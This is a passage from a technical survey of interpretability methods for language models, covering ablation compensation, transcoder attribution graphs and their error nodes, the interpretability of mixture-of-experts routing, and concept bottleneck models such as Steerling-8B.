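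McGrath and colleagues traced the compensation to two sources. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A small total effect is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing, and so is a small direct effect. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because these layers supply information to later layers. The S-inhibition heads similarly affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Freezing everything downstream would block these indirect effects, so the researcher has to choose what to freeze. Path patching does this by holding other heads fixed up to the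 receiver and letting the rest of the model respond.

The Hydra effect also raises the question of which component is responsible for an answer, the one that supplied it or the backup that would have supplied it if the first had been removed. McGrath and colleagues leave this open. The component that acted in the intact run seems the better choice for explaining a particular output. The backup explains why the model would still give the same answer without that component, which matters to someone trying to change the model's behaviour.

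### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit took a great deal of manual work and treats feed-forward layers as background. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a more automatic method that puts those layers at the centre. They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one:

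aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷᵐ = Σ_{l ≤ m} W_dec^{l→m} aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature activations, and ŷᵐ is the predicted output of the feed-forward step at layer m. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at once.

For a given prompt, the researchers replace the feed-forward layers with these features and hold the attention patterns and the rescaling in layer normalisation at their original values. The effect of one feature on another is then the source's activation times a fixed connection weight. These products add up exactly to the target feature's input. An *attribution graph* shows the features as nodes and the products as edges, from the input tokens to the output.

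In one example, a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the right initials. When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features for writing "DA" also weakened, as expected from the graph.

Interventions on arithmetic gave a more surprising confirmation. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit was what 9 plus 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

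### What fixed attention hides

Freezing attention patterns makes the arithmetic of the graph exact, but it removes one of the main ways features affect each other. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects leave out any influence a feature has on where heads attend. For instance, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly works by changing attention patterns.

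Their interventions can't reveal such an influence either, because they also kept attention patterns fixed. Such an experiment can confirm that information travelled along a route, but it prevents the route itself from changing. For prompts where attention is the crucial step, such as "Aunt Sally" and the question about the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues say the problem makes many graphs "essentially useless". QK attribution later addressed part of this problem.

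### How much the graphs explain

Transcoders also fail to reproduce some of the model's computation. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model and let errors accumulate, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test covered only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate might be higher on easier text.

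The graphs use a *local* replacement model, which adds an "error node" at every layer and position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. The local model matches the original output on every prompt only because of these nodes, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

A more useful measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that traces back to input tokens rather than errors. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node doesn't come from errors. In one example graph, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. A graph for the same prompt with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning graphs to a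 readable size usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by another 20%.

Some graphs are much worse. In the graph for a malware request that was disguised with odd capitals and scrambled words, nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised a request it should refuse.

Even low error would not guarantee that transcoders show the mechanism the original model uses. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders revealed a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen kept reactivating one another. The cross-layer version replaced the whole chain with features in the first layer, which is easier to read but may hide steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the two match by perturbing both the original model and the cross-layer version. One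 layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers.

Researchers at five organisations later repeated much of this work on open models. In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others found that the graphs were generally sensible but that error nodes often blocked the important paths. They describe each graph as an "execution trace", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. When a model does addition, the graphs show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits, while other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix. A transcoder can match a model's outputs and still break up this kind of structure.

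One response is to build graphs from the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that with a better attribution method, circuits of neurons could be about as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that with 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, while another did not. The advantage of transcoders seems to depend on how researchers train them and which attribution method they use.

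Another response is to replace the attention layers too. Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B use what the OpenMOSS team calls *complete replacement models*. Attention units appear as nodes beside the transcoder features, so a single graph can show both why information moved and what happened to it afterwards. But replacing more of the model creates more room for error, and Neuronpedia's introduction to these graphs includes no replacement or completeness scores.

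### Five requirements

These cases suggest that an interpretable routing pathway should come with answers to five questions:

1. Why did the component read from this source and not another?
2. What information did it move?
3. Which later components used that information?
4. What happens when someone cuts or alters the route, once compensation has been taken into account?
5. Does the account hold on inputs that researchers did not use to find it?

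An explanation must cover why a head attends to a particular source, because many heads copy whatever they attend to. A name mover that attended to "John" would output "John", so its ability to copy names doesn't explain why the model chose "Mary". Most of the explanation lies in the signals that direct the name mover's attention. Even the indirect-object circuit meets this requirement only in part, since Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

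A list of heads does not show what information they pass to one another. Franco and colleagues translated the indirect-object task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and found that a multilingual model, mGPT, used many of the same heads in each language, but the signals between them were often specific to the language. A diagram of the heads would have looked much the same across languages even though the signals clearly differed. The circuits for closely related languages were more alike, though this link is tentative because it rests on only six pairs of languages.

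Evidence that later layers use a component's output is necessary because they may discard it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal occurred in ordinary runs, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and grew stronger when the researchers strengthened the previous layer's contribution.

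Patrawala and colleagues think that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. Whether or not this explanation is right, decoding a head's output shows only what the head wrote. Path patching to a specific receiver can show whether that information had an effect there. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, the source of the best-known circuit, so this problem may be unusually mild in that model.

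For *interventions*, researchers should report both the total effect, with later components free to change, and the effect with chosen later components frozen. Requiring a large total effect would wrongly exclude the name movers, which supply the answer in the intact model even though removing them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Reporting only the frozen result would hide the other routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that when either of two paths is sufficient, methods that favour small circuits may discard one. Researchers should therefore search for backups whenever the two results differ greatly.

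Changing the signal a route carries is usually more informative than cutting the route. Many kinds of damage can lower the probability of "Mary", but changing the position signal should make the name movers attend to a particular other name. If it does, that supports both the description of what the route carries and the claim that the route matters.

*New inputs* test whether the description is too broad or too narrow. Wang and colleagues predicted that a circuit relying on detecting repeated names would fail when both names were repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they inserted an extra mention of John instead. The prediction was right, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account had not covered.

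The inputs should vary in more than one way, because models differ in what changes their circuits. When Franco and colleagues grouped circuits for the same task by similarity, those in GPT-2 small split according to which name came first, while those in Pythia-160M split according to the wording of the sentence. An account of GPT-2 small tested only on new names, or of Pythia-160M tested only on one template, could pass every test and still describe just one of the model's methods.

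This last requirement applies even to attribution graphs, which aim to explain one prompt at a time. A trace of one run can be a good explanation of why a model gave a particular answer, which may be all an auditor wants to know. But anyone who labels a feature in that trace "names of aunts and uncles" is also predicting what it will respond to in other sentences, and the only way to check the label is to test the feature on some.

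## Is the choice of experts an explanation?

Many large language models use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router explicitly chooses only a few of them to process each token. This saves computation because the model can have many more weights than it uses on any one token. It also leaves an exact record of which experts processed each token at each layer. If every expert had a recognisable function, this record would explain much of the output.

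### From router scores to a weighted sum

The router has one vector of weights for each expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives the expert's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, runs them on x and adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

The sum covers only the chosen experts. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its routing weight.

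Suppose three experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and k is 2. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which total 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The layer drops the third expert. Many models then rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which gives

y = 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x)

The third expert contributes nothing, and would contribute nothing even if its score were 0.99. Real layers have more experts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

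Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss. In the terms used by *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a common form is

αN Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is its average probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If each token goes to one of three experts and all three get equal use, the loss is α. If every token went to the first expert with the probabilities above, it would be about 1.98α. The penalty depends only on how evenly the router spreads the tokens, so a token may go to an expert for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

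### One subject or many features

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* for *superposed* specialisation, in which an expert handles a collection of unrelated, fine-grained features. One expert they describe responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. They reject the domain specialisation hypothesis, the natural guess that each expert specialises in one subject, such as medicine or mathematics.

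Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect these to be unrelated. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, load balancing spreads a training batch's tokens evenly across experts, so if the batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the two models they studied, because its batches contained 4 million tokens and probably covered many subjects.

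To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contributed most to each expert being chosen. They estimated how much each feature added to the expert's *margin*, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be among the top k. In the example above, the second expert has to beat 0.1, so its margin is 0.9. They favoured features that raised the margin mainly on tokens where the expert was active. They then took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

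If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. Random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, so experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but much less so than the domain hypothesis predicts. However, expecting exactly one cluster is strict, since a broad subject such as medicine could easily take up several of the 50 clusters. The result is therefore stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against experts with a loose theme.

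In a second test, which did not depend on the clusters, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including legal texts, scientific papers and code, through gpt-oss-20b. They compared each source's share of an expert's tokens with its share of all tokens. Most of the ratios were close to 1. A few experts received a much larger share of their tokens from one source, such as GitHub, than that source's overall share, so someone who looked only at a "code expert" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

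### Describing when an expert runs

RouterInterp uses these features to write a description of each expert. For each of the expert's top 45 features, it collects passages where the feature is present, some with the expert active and some with it inactive. A language model compares the two sets and describes when the router chooses the expert. A second language model then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages involve the expert, 15 of which do.

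On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49. A lookup of the tokens that most often go to each expert scored 0.30, only slightly better than the 0.26 from always answering "yes". On OLMoE, RouterInterp scored 0.60 and the lookup 0.34. Two people also judged 150 of the gpt-oss-20b examples. They agreed with the language model 86% of the time and with each other 81%, so the automatic scoring seems reasonable.

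The higher score came from using features. When the explainer was given whole passages that were not grouped by feature, it wrote broad descriptions that matched most of the right passages but also many wrong ones, and the score fell to 0.42. Even with features, precision was only 0.47, so slightly more than half of the passages that matched a description did not involve the expert. RouterInterp is a clear improvement on earlier methods, but someone who read its description of an expert would still often be wrong about when the expert runs.

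The sparse autoencoder loses some of the information before anyone writes a description. A classifier that used its features to predict routing scored 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, but only 0.44 in layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructed activations worst. The layer 12 score dropped to 0.19 when the classifier could use only one active feature per token. Routing therefore seems to depend on many features at once, which makes it hard to describe briefly.

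### Cleaner neurons inside mixed experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, calling mixture-of-experts models "inherently interpretable at the expert level". But much of their evidence concerns the neurons inside an expert rather than the router's choice of expert.

They trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activations of 12 models. Probes limited to one neuron usually did much better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense models, which run all their feed-forward weights on every token. The advantage was larger for models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. These probes also did better on OLMoE than on the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many weights per token, so size alone does not explain the result.

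The comparison may still favour experts. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best neuron and tested it only on tokens that had reached that expert. If the router had already filtered out most tokens without the concept, a probe could score well even if the neuron carried little information about the concept.

Even if an expert's neurons are cleaner, its specialisation may still be superposed. Suppose an expert processes both code and recipes, with separate neurons for each. Its neurons would be easy to interpret, but the router's choice of that expert would not show which of the two it was processing. Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction.

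The two papers come closer to a real conflict over whole experts. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. To label an expert, they showed a language model the 20 passages where the expert's weighted output was largest. Most of the labels scored above 0.8 when a second model used them to tell 10 matching passages from 10 others. But answering "yes" for every passage in this test would score 0.67. When Lasy and colleagues applied this labelling method in their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

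The most likely explanation is that the labels describe what an expert does when its output is largest, while RouterInterp is meant to cover every time the expert runs. Luger and colleagues found a similar problem with attention heads, where one head performed three unrelated functions.

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether experts promote the words their labels suggest. They wrote test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, they expected an expert active at "the" to promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most directly to the target word, and it was inactive 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. These results support the labels as descriptions of something the experts do. They do not show that the experts do nothing else, or that the model needed them, since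 the researchers measured contributions without removing any experts.

### Routers designed to be readable

If ordinary routing is hard to interpret, a different router might help. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) give each expert a learned vector called a semantic anchor. The router scores an expert by the cosine of the angle between its anchor and the token's vector, multiplied by a constant. Each choice then has a simple geometric reason, because the router picks experts whose anchors point in a similar direction to the token's vector.

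Researchers traced the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews" through the first layer of one model. The expert with the most weight for "film" mainly received words such as "film" and "movie", and the one for "December" mainly received the names of months. But "1995" went to an expert whose most typical tokens were "Tri", "cost" and "red", and "positive" went to one with "is", "Bell" and "Mah". We can see the model's choice of expert equally well for all four words, but we learn something useful from it for only the first two.

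Ternovtsii and Bilak also trained matching models with ordinary linear routers, using three random starting points for each design. They used a separate language model to measure how similar in meaning each expert's most typical tokens were.

| Training schedule | Cosine router | Linear router |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per token at first, then four | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| Two experts per token at first, then four | 0.326 | 0.325 |

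The schedule affected the result, but the type of router did not. Three language models rated 2,041 individual experts, and their ratings also showed no significant difference between the designs. The models classed 44–54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation and suffixes, and 18–37% as specialists in meaning.

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe determines specialisation and that the benefit of cosine routing is easier inspection. This benefit may be small, because a linear router also has a vector for each expert, which researchers can compare with a token's vector in much the same way. Neither comparison shows what the expert computes.

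In a later design, each expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) lists the words that each of the 8,192 experts in such a model promoted most. For about 15% of the experts, the top words belonged to a single category (for example, "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier"). About 65% were moderately polysemantic, so restricting an expert to one output direction does not guarantee that it has one meaning.

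The clear experts affected the output. Steering the router towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking an expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 23% on relevant prompts, although blocking experts for numbers or connecting words had almost no effect. Steering also worked with ordinary routers, so control does not require a geometric router. In a direct comparison, the probability of time words rose by 107% with a cosine router, and that of place words rose by 293% with a linear one. Because the categories differ, these figures do not show which router is better. The geometric router's remaining advantage is that researchers can find the relevant experts from their positions in the routing space without first running test prompts. All these results come from models with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained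 on Wikipedia articles.

### Separating what experts write

Another design changes the experts' outputs instead of the router. In an ordinary mixture of experts, each expert can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, and the layer adds the outputs together. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each expert reads the whole stream but writes only to its own fixed coordinates. If one expert owns coordinate 5 and another owns coordinate 9, neither can change the other's coordinate within that layer.

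They first compared the designs on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes, where they could measure how much the chosen experts revealed about the cause. The choice of experts was almost equally informative in both designs, revealing 2.97 nats in the ordinary one and 3.01 in the wide one. (A nat is a unit of information, and identifying one of 32 equally likely causes takes about 3.47.) The overlap between experts' outputs was 0.0096 in the ordinary design and zero in the wide one, but the wide design guarantees zero overlap by construction. A better test was to remove the coordinates belonging to one expert, which affected fewer causes in the wide design.

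Mankash and colleagues then trained 19-layer language models and had a language model describe individual output coordinates. The describing model scored each description on new passages where the same coordinate was active (r), and scored another coordinate's description on the same passages (q). Specificity is (r − q)/(1 − q), which is 0 when the two descriptions score equally well.

| Model | Correct description (r) | Borrowed description (q) | Specificity | Prediction loss |
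|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 2.220 |
| Wide experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The ordinary mixture of experts scored highest for correct descriptions, but mostly because its descriptions were vague enough to fit other coordinates too. Its coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions in the same space, which had a specificity of 0.289. This is consistent with Herbst and colleagues' finding of cleaner neurons, because those neurons are inside the experts, while these coordinates hold the sum of several experts' outputs.

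The wide mixture of experts had readable coordinates but predicted text considerably worse than the ordinary one, though the ordinary one also had a third more parameters. The readability scores come from one trained model of each type.

### What the chosen experts change

A list of experts does not by itself meet any of the five requirements for an interpretable routing pathway. RouterInterp helps with the first, which is to explain why the model took a route. This is easier than QK attribution because a router score is a sum over single features, while an attention score is a sum over pairs of features.

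The list of chosen experts does not show which ones mattered. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to remove, including how often the router chooses an expert and the expert's average weight. In three models, they compared the damage from removing the active expert that ranked highest on each statistic with the damage from removing the one that ranked lowest. No statistic reliably predicted which removal would do more harm in any of the 60 tests. An expert's weight on the particular token did better, but only in the last layer of OLMoE.

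Redundancy explains much of this. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts raised the prediction loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, compared with 0.431 in the last layer. An average can hide tokens that depend heavily on one expert, and *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) reports that experts critical for some difficult tokens may get low router scores on others. As with attention, the model could also have reached the same answer with different experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that if two experts have the same output for a token, swapping them changes the routing but not the prediction.

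*RouteVerify* (2026) replaced the routing in every layer with routing from another run. In all nine models tested, this had a larger effect than replacing the routing in one layer or making random changes of similar size. However, routing from a different problem with the same type of error usually had a larger effect than routing from the matched example, so the routing may not have carried information specific to the problem.

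Earlier work found that sequences of experts across layers, or paths, have clearer meanings than single experts. For example, a colon takes one path in a clock time and another in computer code. This is possible even if every expert is polysemantic, because there are far more combinations of experts than individual experts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) builds on this work by testing what such a path does.

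Researchers identified the expert that a group of related tokens used most often in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then raised the router scores of those experts, which together form a path through the layers, while the model generated text. When they forced a colon in Python code onto the path for clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote, compared with 2% for a random path. This is good evidence that the path affects the format of the text.

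Part of the effect came from the digits themselves, which make further digits more likely. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

Paths for subjects had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion raised the total probability of English religious words from about 0.1% to 0.8%, seven times the figure for a random path. Because Chinese and English words share no tokens, the path must have carried something more general than specific words. Yet the subject of the generated text hardly changed. Only two of the nine subjects tested, religion and money, had strong effects. Forcing the path for nature made words about nature *less* likely and religious words more likely, so a path's name does not reliably predict its effect.

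The interventions also gave the chosen experts more influence than usual, since the forced expert had a weight of about 0.96, while the top expert normally has about 0.42. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not reproduce the effect at any of these weights, so it depends on both which expert is chosen and how much weight it has. This is consistent with Engmann and colleagues' results, because boosting an expert can change the output even if the model did not need it. But the religion effect was absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

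The closest thing to a complete pathway comes from the wide-expert model, which continues "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Mankash and colleagues traced four coordinates in different layers, each supporting the next, with labels such as "numeric literals" and "measurements and distances". Removing any one of them weakened the next step more than removing at least 95% of the other active coordinates in its layer did. The four were also active in prompts about other angles, but barely active in prompts about how many sides a shape has.

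This account covers what each expert wrote, how later experts used it and what happened when it was removed, and it includes a few new inputs. But removing all four coordinates only lowered the probability of "degrees" from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the support for that word came from elsewhere. All four were also active at the final token, "90". The experts at that token could process information about a right angle only after attention had brought it there, and a record of expert choices does not show how attention moved it.

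## Models that predict through named concepts

Mankash and colleagues could trace four steps towards "degrees" only after using a language model to identify what each coordinate stood for. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the designers choose the concepts first and then train the model to base its predictions on them.

The model has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into concept scores, and a label predictor f turns those scores into a prediction:

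ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In a common test, x is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 visual attributes such as black wings, and the label is one of 200 species. In the simplest version, each concept's score estimates the probability that the concept is present. If the label predictor is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of concept scores, so a reader can see how much each attribute contributed.

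Training requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as the species, and it combines a loss for each:

L = L_task(ŷ, y) + λL_concept(ĉ, c)

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three ways to train the concept encoder and the label predictor. They can be trained jointly, with the encoder first, or independently, so that the label predictor learns from the true concepts instead of the encoder's estimates. Joint training lets errors in predicting the label change the concept scores, which is one way unintended information can get into them.

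Users can also correct a concept's value when they run the model. Suppose a species' score is 2 × (black wings) + 1 × (hooked beak), and the encoder gives a badly lit photograph 0.2 for black wings and 0.9 for a hooked beak. The score is 1.3. If an ornithologist sets "black wings" to 1, the score rises to 2.9, which may change the predicted species. This resembles activation patching, except that the variable being changed already has a name.

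### Attention over concepts

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, applied the same idea to attention in image classifiers. The queries still come from the input, usually patches of an image, but the keys and values come from vectors that stand for named concepts. Each patch divides its attention among the concepts, and averaging over patches gives each concept c a relevance γ꜀(x). The score for class i is then

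Σ꜀ γ꜀(x)β꜀ᵢ

where β꜀ᵢ comes from the value and output matrices and is the same for every image. This removes one of the problems with ordinary attention maps, which leave out what each position contributes. Here, the attention weights and one fixed table are enough to calculate every class score.

In one demonstration, the model classified handwritten digits as odd or even, using the ten digits as its concepts. When it classified an 8 as odd, the attention weights showed that the error came from giving more attention to the concept "9" than to "8". Suppose the weights were 0.6 for "9" and 0.4 for "8", and that full attention to "9" adds 3 to the log odds of "odd" while full attention to "8" subtracts 3. The log odds would be 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the model would answer "odd".

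Rigotti and colleagues call their model's explanations "faithful by design" because they prove that setting a concept's relevance to zero must lower the probability of the class that concept most supports. The proof holds even if the concept called "9" has nothing to do with nines. An extra loss, λ‖A − H‖², ties the names to the digits by penalising differences between the attention weights A and weights H that people have specified. With 7,000 training images, the model reached 99% accuracy whether λ was 2 or 0, although nothing ties the names to the digits when λ is 0. The extra loss helped the model learn from little data, improving accuracy by about 5% when it had only 100 to 500 images.

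### From birds to language

Concept bottlenecks are harder to build for language models than for bird classifiers, where a list of 112 attributes may be enough, because no list covers everything that affects the choice of the next word. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) addressed this by adding unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The model's output layer received only the sum of the known and unknown concept vectors.

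*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a later model from the same company. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It processes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

To build its list of concepts, the company had a language model tag 44 million short chunks of text, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. Clustering, filtering and merging reduced these to 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them about subject matter, with a few for tone, references to demographic groups and alignment. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts. The concepts therefore had names before Steerling-8B was trained, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features in a model that is already trained, and someone has to name them afterwards.

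The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix. It splits the final residual stream vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ is the sum of the known concepts' vectors Kᵢ, each multiplied by an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The unknown part û is a similar sum over roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts, and the residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at once. Since the unembedding is linear, the logit of token y splits in the same way:

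ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the token's row of the unembedding matrix.

Suppose the known concepts add 1.4 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts add 0.9 and the residual adds 0.8. The logit is 3.1, and the coverage is (1.4 + 0.9)/3.1, or 74%. But only the known concepts have names, and they account for 45% of the logit.

The sum is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual as h − k̂ − û. With the residual included, the output layer receives the same vector as without the concept module. Anyone could split another model's final vector into arbitrary directions plus a remainder and get an equally exact sum. Error nodes make attribution graphs match the original model in the same way.

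What distinguishes Steerling-8B is training that encourages the concepts to be meaningful and the residual to be small. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

If a concept's activations at a chunk's two tokens are 0.5 and 0.4, this probability is 0.7. A second loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also applies dropout to the residual, so the model can't rely on it completely.

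### What the measurements cover

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens. A shorter run of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training, then corrected several problems. Guide Labs reports four interpretability metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Before mid-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting known concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between known and unknown parts | 1.907 | 1.546 |
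| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | Share of the logit that comes from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Match between a concept's name and the tokens it most promotes | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The low concept loss is weaker evidence of accurate concept prediction than it looks, because nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk. In one test, the labelling model found about eight per chunk. If the loss is an average over concepts, as its size suggests, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0022.

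The 0.876 contribution includes unknown concepts as well as known ones, so it is not the share of a prediction that people can understand. It also sums absolute values. If the known concepts add 3 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 2.5 and the residual adds 1, the metric is 5.5/6.5, or 85%, although the concepts together supply only 0.5 of the final logit of 1.5.

Alignment is better evidence of whether the names are accurate, because the main training run included no loss that directly rewarded it. To measure alignment, a language model rated how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its label. The average rating of 3.77 out of 5 suggests that most names are roughly right and some are not.

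To study scaling, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, in both autoregressive and diffusion versions. All four metrics improved with more computing power. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these models, and the fitted curves predicted its contribution and alignment fairly well, at 0.919 and 3.87. Its independence loss was better than the predicted 2.19, though part of that improvement came after mid-training changed the loss.

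More training did not always help. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then declined, and the independence loss rose sharply in the final third.

Guide Labs concludes that the concept module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models scale. The module's share of the model supports this, falling from about 89% at 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. But this change in share also makes the scaling curves harder to interpret, because it puts the smallest models with concepts at a disadvantage and may exaggerate how quickly such models improve with scale.

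On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The models in the comparison used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concept module may not be the reason for Steerling-8B's lower scores. They also differed in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect. These three models date from 2023 and 2024, so matching them is now a modest standard.

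The small loss of capability may also depend on the residual. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, removing the residual raised the concept contribution to 1.0 by construction, but Guide Labs kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. Ismail and colleagues had reported only a small loss from their design without a residual, so it remains uncertain how much a strict bottleneck reduces capability.

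### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training makes a particular kind of explanation meet five conditions. Steerling-8B meets some of them more clearly than others.

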